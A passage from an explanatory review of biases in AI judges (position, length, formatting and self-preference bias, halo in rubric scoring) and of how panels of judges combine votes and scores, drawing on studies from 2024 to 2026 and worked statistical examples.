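Tests of accuracy are less favourable to judging each criterion in a separate call. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives each kind of verdict equal weight. Across twelve judges, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also wrote reasons. Asking for reasons improved accuracy on average when the judges considered all the criteria together, but reduced it when they considered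 each one separately.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models judge material from seven benchmarks, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Their main conclusions were the same either way. One was that, on criteria with graded scales, judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. For the OpenAI and Google models, judging one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much.

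Separate calls are probably worth the extra cost when the sub-scores themselves matter, for example in feedback that tells a student what to improve. If only the total matters, the case for them is weak.

### Are overall scores more trustworthy than sub-scores?

AI judges often agree more closely with people on one overall score than on separate criteria. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of 0.60 on essays with a single score. On essays with six criteria, its average kappa was at most 0.32. The essays and scales also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap.

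Halo doesn't seem to be the main problem in that study. On a 5-point scale, with short prompts that only named the criteria, Llama was 0.12 points stricter than people on cohesion but more than a point stricter on grammar. It distinguished the criteria, but not in the way the human raters did. Adding full descriptions of each criterion lowered its average agreement on the six criteria from 0.32 to 0.24, although a full description helped when Llama gave a single overall score.

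An AI judge's overall verdict also doesn't always follow from its sub-scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in overall verdicts the sub-scores could explain, allowing for any weighting of the criteria and for interactions between them. The share ranged from 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 74% for GPT-4o mini. A low share could mean that a judge considers things outside the rubric or that its scores are noisy. A high share doesn't rule out halo, because one impression could determine both the sub-scores and the verdict.

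Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, show that halo can look like accuracy when an AI judge is checked against human sub-scores. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, and took reference scores from the 12 most consistent of 80 human raters, after correcting for severity. GPT-4.1 scored each criterion in a separate call. Its scores for language complexity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human complexity scores. When it gave only an overall score, the correlation with those same human scores was 0.93. For willingness to communicate, the correlation was 0.34 with the separate score and 0.91 with the overall score.

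The overall score did so well because the human reference scores for these criteria were almost the same as the human overall scores, with correlations of at least 0.976. The human raters had given their overall score first, so their sub-scores may contain halo too. If so, a judge that separated the criteria could look worse than one that repeated its overall impression. Llama 3.1, however, matched the human scores for complexity and logicality better when it scored those criteria directly.

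Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether a judge could find the strengths and weaknesses within one learner's work. They put the scores for all ten criteria on a common scale and compared each with the learner's average. A criterion counted as a relative strength if its score was at least one standard deviation (calculated across essays) above that average, and as a relative weakness if it was at least that far below. A judge that gives every criterion the same score can't pass this test, however well it ranks the learners. The table shows the average results on a scale where 100 is perfect and about 12 is chance. The measure penalises false alarms more than missed cases.

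| Rater | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

The averages in Bannò and colleagues' study only weakly support their conclusion that AI judges tend to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses, while people are better at finding strengths. GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models to beat the human rater on weaknesses, and Llama was slightly ahead of the human rater on strengths. All four models were well above chance but far from perfect, and the average of two human raters beat every model.

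## Can a judge's preference for length, position or its own model family be measured?

All three preferences can be measured, but not equally well. Position is the easiest, because an analyst can swap the order of two answers and ask the judge again. To detect a judge's preference for its own model family, the analyst can compare its scores with those that judges from other families give the same answers. Length is the hardest, because longer answers are often better, and ratings alone show only whether one judge favors length more than another does.

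### Severity that depends on the answer

In the basic many-facet Rasch model, a strict judge is equally strict with every answer. An interaction term lets severity change with the kind of answer:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k − interaction of judge and kind of answer

Suppose a judge has a severity of 0.3, with an interaction of 0 for short answers and −0.5 for long ones. Its severity is then 0.3 for short answers and −0.2 for long ones. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 65% higher for a long answer than for a short one of the same quality. A change in severity like this is called differential rater functioning, and the same interaction term can measure it across criteria, languages or the order of questions in a prompt.

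In the earlier pass-or-fail example, judge A passed 60 answers that judge B failed, and B passed 20 that A failed, which made B stricter by about 1.1 logits. Suppose those answers were all short, and that among long answers each judge passes 30 that the other fails. The judges are equally strict on long answers, so B's severity relative to A's is about 1.1 logits lower for long answers than for short ones. This holds even if the long answers are much better than the short ones, because quality cancels within each group.

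But the counts don't reveal which judge is biased. B may reward length while A ignores it, A may penalise length while B ignores it, or both may reward it, B more than A. If we write each judge's length preference as the panel's average plus that judge's deviation, the equation becomes:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = (quality + average preference × length) + judge's deviation × length − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

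The ratings identify the deviation but not the average preference, which becomes part of the estimated quality like any other shared bias.

### Nine models and a hate-speech questionnaire

Sachdeva and Boudol used interaction terms to find out where AI raters differ from people. They drew on a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. All nine AI raters flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (r = 0.52).

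This readiness varied with the question, with a significant interaction in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech", but were generally more reluctant than their overall severity predicted to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. For example, 65% of people but only 22% of the AI raters judged a comment that crudely told an immigrant to learn the language to be dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally than people do.

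The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, with 82 of 126 interactions significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models tended to flag comments about Black people less readily than expected, while the less capable ones tended to flag them more readily.

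Sachdeva and Boudol don't give the significance level behind these counts. The loosest level they mark in their charts is 10%. At that level, chance alone would produce about 9 of the 90 and 13 of the 126, so chance doesn't explain the overall pattern. The two counts aren't comparable, because the analysis by target group used 5,990 comments and could detect much smaller effects than the analysis by question, which used 70.

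Leanings shared by all nine models are visible here only because the human ratings served as anchors. If the human raters flagged too few comments about Muslims, the models may have been right.

The effect of question order didn't depend on the human ratings in this way, because Sachdeva and Boudol could change the order themselves. They had the models rate the same comments with the questions reversed, so that genocide came first. For four of the nine models, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories fell significantly, by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. These were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5, the four least capable models on a general index.

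### Adding biases to paired comparisons

Many AI judges choose between two answers and give no scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which predicts such choices from the difference in quality, can take similar extra terms. If answer A comes first in the prompt:

log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = quality of A − quality of B + position bonus + length weight × (length of A − length of B) + affinity for A − affinity for B

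The position bonus is positive for a judge that favours the first answer. Affinity is the judge's extra preference for a particular model's answers, such as its own. Severity doesn't appear because it applies equally to both answers and cancels out. Paired comparisons therefore remove severity, but not preferences for a feature that only one answer has.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to GPT-4's comparisons of answers and its scores for single answers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations from 2023. The last column below converts each estimate into the chance that the judge picks the favoured answer when two answers are equally good.

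| Term | Estimate (logits) | 95% interval | Chance of picking the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (negative favours the second answer) | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 54% |
| Length, per standard deviation | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Same model family as the judge | +0.411 | None given | 60% |

Only the length estimate is clearly different from zero. The printed interval for position includes zero, but its upper limit may be a misprint. An upper limit of −0.076 would exclude zero and put the estimate almost exactly in the middle of the interval.

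A more basic problem with the estimate of family preference is that the data may come from only one judge. Katoch and colleagues report how much position bias varies "across judges", but GPT-4 is the only judge they name. If it was the only one, the data can't show whether it favours OpenAI's models, because adding any amount to its affinity for those models and subtracting the same amount from their quality leaves every prediction unchanged. The fitting method penalises large values, so it would still return an estimate, but one that depends on the penalty. Katoch and colleagues also report that models from the judge's own family received the largest upward corrections, which is puzzling because removing favouritism should lower their estimated ability.

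The point about scheduling is more convincing. In the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1's answers were shown second far more often than first, while Llama-13B's were mostly shown first. If a judge favours the second answer, this schedule helps Claude, and more comparisons on the same schedule would make the result more precise without removing the bias. The rankings with and without the corrections had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed order.

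Katoch and colleagues also simulated tournaments among 30 models with six kinds of schedule. The corrected model usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple win rates or average scores did. The gap was largest for unbalanced schedules, such as Swiss tournaments, which pair models with similar records. In some of these, the simple methods stopped improving well short of the true ranking. But win rates are misleading in a Swiss tournament even with a perfect judge, because better models face harder opponents. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would correct for that without any bias terms, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the gain came from modelling bias.

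### Swapping the order

If a judge sees each pair in both orders, the quality gap stays the same but the position bonus moves to the other answer. Suppose answer A wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the quality gap, and half their difference, 0.90, is the position bonus. This method requires no human ratings and works even if every judge on the panel has the same bias.

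In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders. The judges chose the first answer 78% of the time, and in 55% of pairs they named a different winner when the order changed.

The judge from the Gemma 2 family changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, a rate too high for random error to explain. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently in each order, it names different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q names different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 78.8% when q is about 0.88.

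Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the essay study of the same title), reached nearly the opposite conclusion by showing five judges two identical answers. They picked the first and second answers at rates within 4 percentage points of each other. Both the judges and the test were different, however. A judge can easily call identical answers a tie, but may have to choose between different answers of similar quality, and their order can then affect the choice. Testing with identical answers can therefore make position bias look smaller than it is in real comparisons.

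The usual remedy for position bias is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. This cancels the position bonus but also discards some correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better, the rule lowered all five of Soumik's judges' agreement with the correct labels by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

### Why the average preference for length is harder

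Changing an answer's length always changes something else about it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information an answer contains. Some of that information is useful, so part of an apparent preference for length may be a preference for better answers.

Suppose that answers one standard deviation longer are really 0.4 logits better, and that a judge's bias toward length adds another 0.3. A regression of the judge's verdicts on length will find an effect of 0.7. An analyst who removes all of this as bias will also remove the 0.4 that reflects a real difference in quality.

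This is a risk for the best-known correction, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard on which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the correction as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then predicts the verdict if both answers were the same length. The correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge favored length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters' own preference for length was justified.

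*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the prediction also needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model always writes long answers, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how its short answers would score. One solution is to prompt the model for shorter answers.

Differences between judges are easier to establish. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four automated judges and found that three preferred longer answers, while Skywork showed no such preference. All four judged the same kind of material, so a link between length and quality can't easily explain the difference.

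Human scores can serve as a reference for measuring a judge's average preference for length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, subtracts the human score from the AI score for each answer and tests whether the difference grows with length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The simulation had built in this effect, but the tutorial's earlier checks of reliability and agreement had missed it.

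That test measures only how much more the AI judge favors length than the human raters do, and human raters can favor length too. A wider spread of scores can also look like a preference for length. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation with length of 0.38, as in the tutorial. A judge that ignored length but spread its scores 20% more widely would still show an effect of about 0.08 points. Many of the judges in the essay studies compressed the scale instead, so this test could make them appear to penalize length. Adding the human score to the regression as a second predictor reduces this scale problem.

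### Editing the answers

A more direct test is to change an answer's length without improving it. If the two versions are equally good, the quality terms in the Bradley-Terry equation cancel, and a consistent preference must come from the edit.

Soumik tested for a length preference with 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a version that an AI model had expanded to nearly three times the length without adding any facts. The bias score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

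| Judge | Bias toward the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

A judge could avoid this bias by preferring short answers, so Soumik added 25 pairs that each compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Together, the tests suggest that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded completeness but not padding, while the other three rewarded both.

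With only 50 pairs, the standard error of each score could be as high as 0.14, so neither negative score is clearly different from zero. Zero may also be the wrong target, because if padding makes an answer worse, a good judge should prefer the short version. In that case, GPT-4o's neutral score would be slightly too generous. The same AI model wrote all the padding, and judges might react differently to padding written by a person.

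Soumik measured formatting bias in the same way, by presenting the same content as plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B. Because formatting might make an answer easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are a small sample, but the gap for those four judges is too large for readability alone to explain.

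### Does a judge favour its own family?

Editing can't turn one model's answer into another's, so tests of family preference need a different kind of comparison. A judge from a strong family should prefer its own family's answers to those of other families, because they are better, so that preference alone doesn't show bias.

Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can be badly misleading. Their four judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A different model from each family wrote the answers, so no judge rated its own. The table gives each family's share of wins, counting a pair as half a win if the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The "misleading difference" is based on the comparison above, while the "corrected difference" compares the judge's support for its own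 family with the other three judges' support for that family.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Misleading difference (points) | Corrected difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The misleading difference mostly measures how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but the two favour their own families equally when the comparison holds the answers fixed.

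This is why family preference is easier to measure than length preference. If all the judges prefer longer answers, their ratings can't separate that preference from a real difference in quality. But only one of these four judges belongs to Qwen's family, so the other three judges' ratings of Qwen answers can serve as a control. Ratings alone can therefore show that judges favour their own families on average. They can't show whether all four judges overrate Qwen, because that would raise both of Qwen's percentages equally.

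A judge might also recognise real merits in its own family's answers that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues checked this with 248 pairs on which two human annotators agreed. Adding the human verdict to the statistical model only raised the estimated family preference from 0.370 to 0.382 logits. The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs they saw, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

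Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, it reads. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to words in their own family's answers as to words in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else about the answers could make them both predictable and appealing.

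Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers, and three trained people scored each one. In simplified form, their regression is:

judge's score = judge's general level + sensitivity × human score + self-preference (own answers only) + family preference (family's answers only) + error

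The first term accounts for severity, and the second for how strongly the judge responds to quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of their model families higher than the human scores predicted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The human scores were noisy, which makes this method less reliable. If a model's answers are better than others with the same human score, and the model notices this when judging, it will appear to favour itself.

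### Self-preference in clinical grading

Two studies of medical questions show that a judge's severity can easily be mistaken for self-preference, or hide it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote which. The table compares how each model rated its own answers with how the other seven rated them. The average ranks are derived from the paper's win rates, and 1 is the best rank.

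| Judge | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Self-preference (places) | Difference in score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
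| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Scores can hide this preference when a judge is severe. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of rival answers. Terra is probably a severe judge that marks all answers down, and marks its rivals' answers down more than its own. Ranks avoid this problem because severity doesn't change the order of a judge's scores.

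Ranks also limit how much favoritism a judge can show. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. Its 0.97 is close to the maximum possible, so it doesn't show that Opus favors its own answers less than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared how often judges marked answers correct. Four of the five models passed their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other families did, while Qwen3-4B passed its own 4.4 points less often. The calculation doesn't subtract each judge's general leniency, so we can't tell how much of the reported gap is favouritism. For example, if a judge passes 10 points more of its own answers than outside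 judges do, but also 8 points more of everyone else's, its self-preference is only 2 points.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. It was still 1.26 places when they removed the rubric. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself.

Some apparent self-preference may be simple error. A model that answers a question wrongly because it misunderstands the subject will probably misjudge the answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own poor answer with how often it favours a similarly poor answer from an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers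 with those of a trusted "gold" judge, which controls for real differences in quality if the gold judge is accurate.

Ansari and colleagues don't yet have a reference to check their judges against, because their review by physicians is incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers three places higher than the other seven judges did, but some of that gap could be due to the other judges' errors.

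## When does averaging several judges cancel their biases?

Averaging cancels judges' biases to the extent that they point in opposite directions. If every judge scores every answer, differences in severity can't change the ranking. But the averaged score still reflects the judges' average preference for features such as length, and averaging doesn't reduce any error that all of them make.

### The parts of a score

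A simple equation in points, without the Rasch model's logits, shows why:

score = quality − judge's severity + shared error on this answer + judge's own error on this answer

The shared error is whatever the judges all get wrong about an answer in the same way, such as missing a false date. It includes the panel's average preference for length. The last term, each judge's own error, includes the judge's deviation from that average and chance variation between attempts.

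*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) presents a general model of panels that select papers, job applicants or AI systems. The model also separates the bias that everyone has from the bias that only the members of one panel share. Averaging the panel's judgments removes neither, but replacing the panel with differently trained judges could remove the second.

The mean of J judges' scores is:

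mean score = quality − average severity + shared error + average of the judges' own errors

### Severity and the ranking

When every judge scores every answer, the average severity is the same for every answer. Three judges with severities of 0, 1 and 2 points lower each answer's average score by one point, which leaves the order unchanged. Severity lowers scores by less near the top of a scale, as the worked example for the Rasch model showed, but the order is still preserved because each judge's expected score rises with quality, and so does the average of those expected scores.

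Severity still matters when there is a pass mark. Arbuzov draws the same distinction between choosing a fixed number of winners, where an equal shift in all the scores changes nothing, and accepting everything above a pass mark, where it can change the result.

Severity can also distort the ranking when different judges score different answers. Suppose answers X and Y both deserve 8 points, and judges A, B, C and D have severities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

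| Assignment | Mean score of X | Mean score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A and B score X, C and D score Y | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| All four judges score both | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| A and D score X, B and C score Y | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last plan needs half as many scores as the second, but it works only because the two pairs have the same average severity. Nobody could arrange that for two answers without already knowing the severities. It is easier for a leaderboard, which averages many answers from each AI system, because the judges can take turns.

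*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models that both answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and judged the answers. The table shows how often each plan's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice, with five scores per question for each model.

| Plan | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each answer | 33% |
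| All five judges score one answer to each question | 27% |
| The judges take turns over five answers to each question | 20% |

Having the five judges take turns did better than using all five on the same answer because it covered more answers, so a single lucky or unlucky answer mattered less.

The judges were stricter with some models than with others. Qwen 2.5, for example, placed its own answers joint first, while the panel as a whole placed them last. Severity alone can't explain the first row, because a judge who is equally strict with every model doesn't change their order. Taking turns gives each judge's favouritism the same weight as in the full panel but doesn't remove it. Because the panel's ranking was the standard of comparison, the test couldn't detect errors that all five judges shared.

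### A panel keeps its average preference

Suppose that for each standard deviation of extra length, two judges add 0.4 and 0.3 points and a third subtracts 0.1. The panel's mean score then rises by 0.2 points per standard deviation. An answer two standard deviations longer than an equally good rival therefore gains 0.4 points, even if every judge scores both answers. The panel is less biased than the first two judges but more biased than the third.

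Adding similar judges would bring the panel closer to the average preference of such judges, which needn't be zero. An analyst could instead cancel the preferences by giving the third judge seven times the weight of each of the others, since 0.4 + 0.3 − 7 × 0.1 = 0. But if the judges' own errors are independent and equally large, the weighted panel would be only about as precise as 1.6 equally weighted judges. The analyst would also need to know each judge's preference, which they can't learn from ratings alone.

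Position bias is an exception, because swapping the order of the answers cancels it. Arbuzov notes that swapping can't cancel a bias toward length, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

A panel's verdict can depend on which judges are on it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models tried to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. The models came from two lineages, one of which tended to choose an early step and the other a late step or none. All four chose the same step in only 3 of 57 cases. A label that combines their choices depends on how many judges come from each lineage, and the choices alone don't show which lineage is right.

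### The effective number of judges

We can now work out how much a panel reduces random error. Suppose the shared error varies from answer to answer with a variance of S, and each judge's own error has a variance of V. If the judges' own errors are independent of one another, averaging divides their variance by J:

error variance of the mean = S + V/J

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. To put this in terms of correlation, let ρ be the share of one judge's error variance that is common to all the judges:

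ρ = S / (S + V)

This is also the correlation between two judges' errors, not between their scores. Two excellent judges' scores would correlate highly simply because both recognise good answers.

If the judges were completely independent, the mean of n of them would have an error variance of (S + V)/n. Setting this equal to S + V/J and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

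As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to AI judges. Here are the results for a correlation of 0.4, with one judge's error variance set to 1.

| Judges | Error variance of the mean | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
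| 3 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The second judge removes 30% of a single judge's error variance, and the third removes another 10%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it combined two to five different models to rate sentiment and toxicity. The second model brought the largest improvement, and models after the third added little. Independent judges also bring diminishing returns, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of correlation. But the error of independent judges' average keeps shrinking toward zero as more judges are added.

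A panel can also become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. In an example from Arbuzov, twelve judges have biases that correlate at 0.9, while their chance errors are independent. Averaging reduces the chance error to 29% of one judge's, so the panel's scores hardly change when it repeats the judging. But averaging reduces bias only as much as it would for 1.1 judges with independent biases.

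Even the effective number can be too flattering, because a correlation ignores any error that is the same for every answer. If all the judges are half a point too generous, their errors may still be uncorrelated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore keep the two apart. In the terms used here:

average squared error = (average bias)² + S + V/J

An average bias of half a point adds 0.25 to a panel's squared error, no matter how many judges are on the panel. Like average severity, it can't change a ranking.

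### When a majority is wrong

Many panels vote instead of averaging scores. The classic result about voting is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785, which applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each judge has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the judges are right or wrong independently, then the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows (with an odd number of judges, to avoid ties).

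If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. AI judges might be this inaccurate on fluent answers with well-hidden mistakes. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of all answers are this misleading.

| Judges | Ordinary answers | Misleading answers | All answers |
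|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Each judge is right 64% of the time overall, and an unlimited panel is right 80% of the time, which is the share of answers that don't mislead the judges. Someone who read Condorcet carelessly would expect near-certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the general result that, in the limit, a group's performance is "as good as the facts". Accuracy falls slightly between 21 judges and an unlimited number, because the extra votes can hardly improve the verdicts on ordinary answers but still worsen the verdicts on misleading ones.

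In this example, a very large panel gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, even though the correlation between two judges' errors is only about 0.06, which would suggest a ceiling of 16 effective judges. The effective number of judges describes the error variance of an average and doesn't translate directly into the accuracy of a vote.

None of the judges in the table influences another, and their votes are independent once we know which kind of answer they are judging. Across all answers, however, their votes are correlated, because a misleading answer misleads them all. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this is a general problem. If we consider all the questions a panel might face, it is plausible that judges are usually right, but their errors are correlated. If we fix everything that influences them all, such as the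 evidence they share, independence becomes plausible, but on some questions they will usually be wrong.

### Mean, median, minimum or weighted average?

The choice of rule determines which errors can cancel. The last two columns of this table show the result of applying each rule to the three judges with length preferences of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1, assuming no other errors. The long and short answers are one standard deviation above and below the average length.

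| Rule | What it can cancel | Bonus for a long answer | Bonus for a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Errors that add up to zero | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Median | Extreme errors by a minority of judges | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Minimum | Generosity that at least one judge avoids | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Weighted average (1:1:7) | Errors that add up to zero after weighting | 0 | 0 |

The median does worse than the mean here because it ignores the one judge whose preference would have offset the others'. It does better when the judge it ignores is broken. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes software that records a zero whenever it can't read a judge's reply, which happened with a third of one small model's replies on a multilingual dataset. If one of three judges gets a zero this way and the other two give the answer a 4, the mean is 2.7 but the median is still 4. The median works as long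 as fewer than half the judges are broken in this way.

Acharya and colleagues show that one broken judge can move the mean without limit, but only if its scores fall outside the scale. With three judges and a scale of 0 to 4, one judge can move the mean by at most 1.33 points. They tested a version of the median that considers all the criteria together. When they replaced 30% of three judges' scores with random extremes, its typical error was 1.18 points, compared with 1.45 for the mean. When they substituted zeros, the gap was at most 0.3. On undamaged scores, this median increased the error by no more than 6.4%, and when they added unbiased noise, the mean was slightly better. The median therefore offers some protection against corrupted scores and adds fairly little error otherwise, although discarding unreadable replies would remove one of the main reasons to use it.

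The median can also remove a bias that remains in the mean. Suppose judges independently give an answer the right whole-number score 40% of the time, a score one point too high 45% of the time, and a score one point too low 15% of the time. In a large panel, the mean will be 0.3 points too high, but the median will be right because fewer than half the scores are too high and fewer than half are too low. If the share of high scores rises from 45% to 55%, the median will be one point too high.

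Taking the minimum makes sense when judges miss faults more often than they invent them. But it also tends to select the largest underestimate, just as taking the highest of several scores tends to select the largest overestimate, as Arbuzov points out. If five equally good judges have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest score will be about 1.2 standard deviations too low on average, and with ten judges about 1.5. In the length example, the minimum penalises both long and short answers, because at least one judge marks each kind down for its length.

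A milder version for votes is to reject an answer if a few judges object. Suppose each of five independent judges rejects 30% of bad answers and 5% of good ones:

| Objections needed | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 47% | 2% |
| 1 | 83% | 23% |

The majority vote makes this shared leniency worse, while rejecting an output after only two objections partly corrects it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges with this problem were weak at spotting invalid outputs, which limited the accuracy of any vote among them. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page about the same research, reports that a majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting an output when at least 4 of 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. Part of this advantage may exist because about 10% of the judges' replies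 were missing or malformed, which harmed the majority vote more. A correction based on human labels reduced the error further, to 1.2%. Choosing how many objections to require also takes evidence from outside the panel, because a panel that was too strict would need the opposite adjustment.

Finally, a weighted average or vote can give more influence to the more accurate judges. Kohli compared several rules with nine judges who decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main dataset, a simple majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% when votes were weighted by each judge's accuracy and 70.7% with Dawid and Skene's model. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weighting by accuracy made little difference. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between judges' errors, which helped on one dataset but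 did worse than the simple majority on another.

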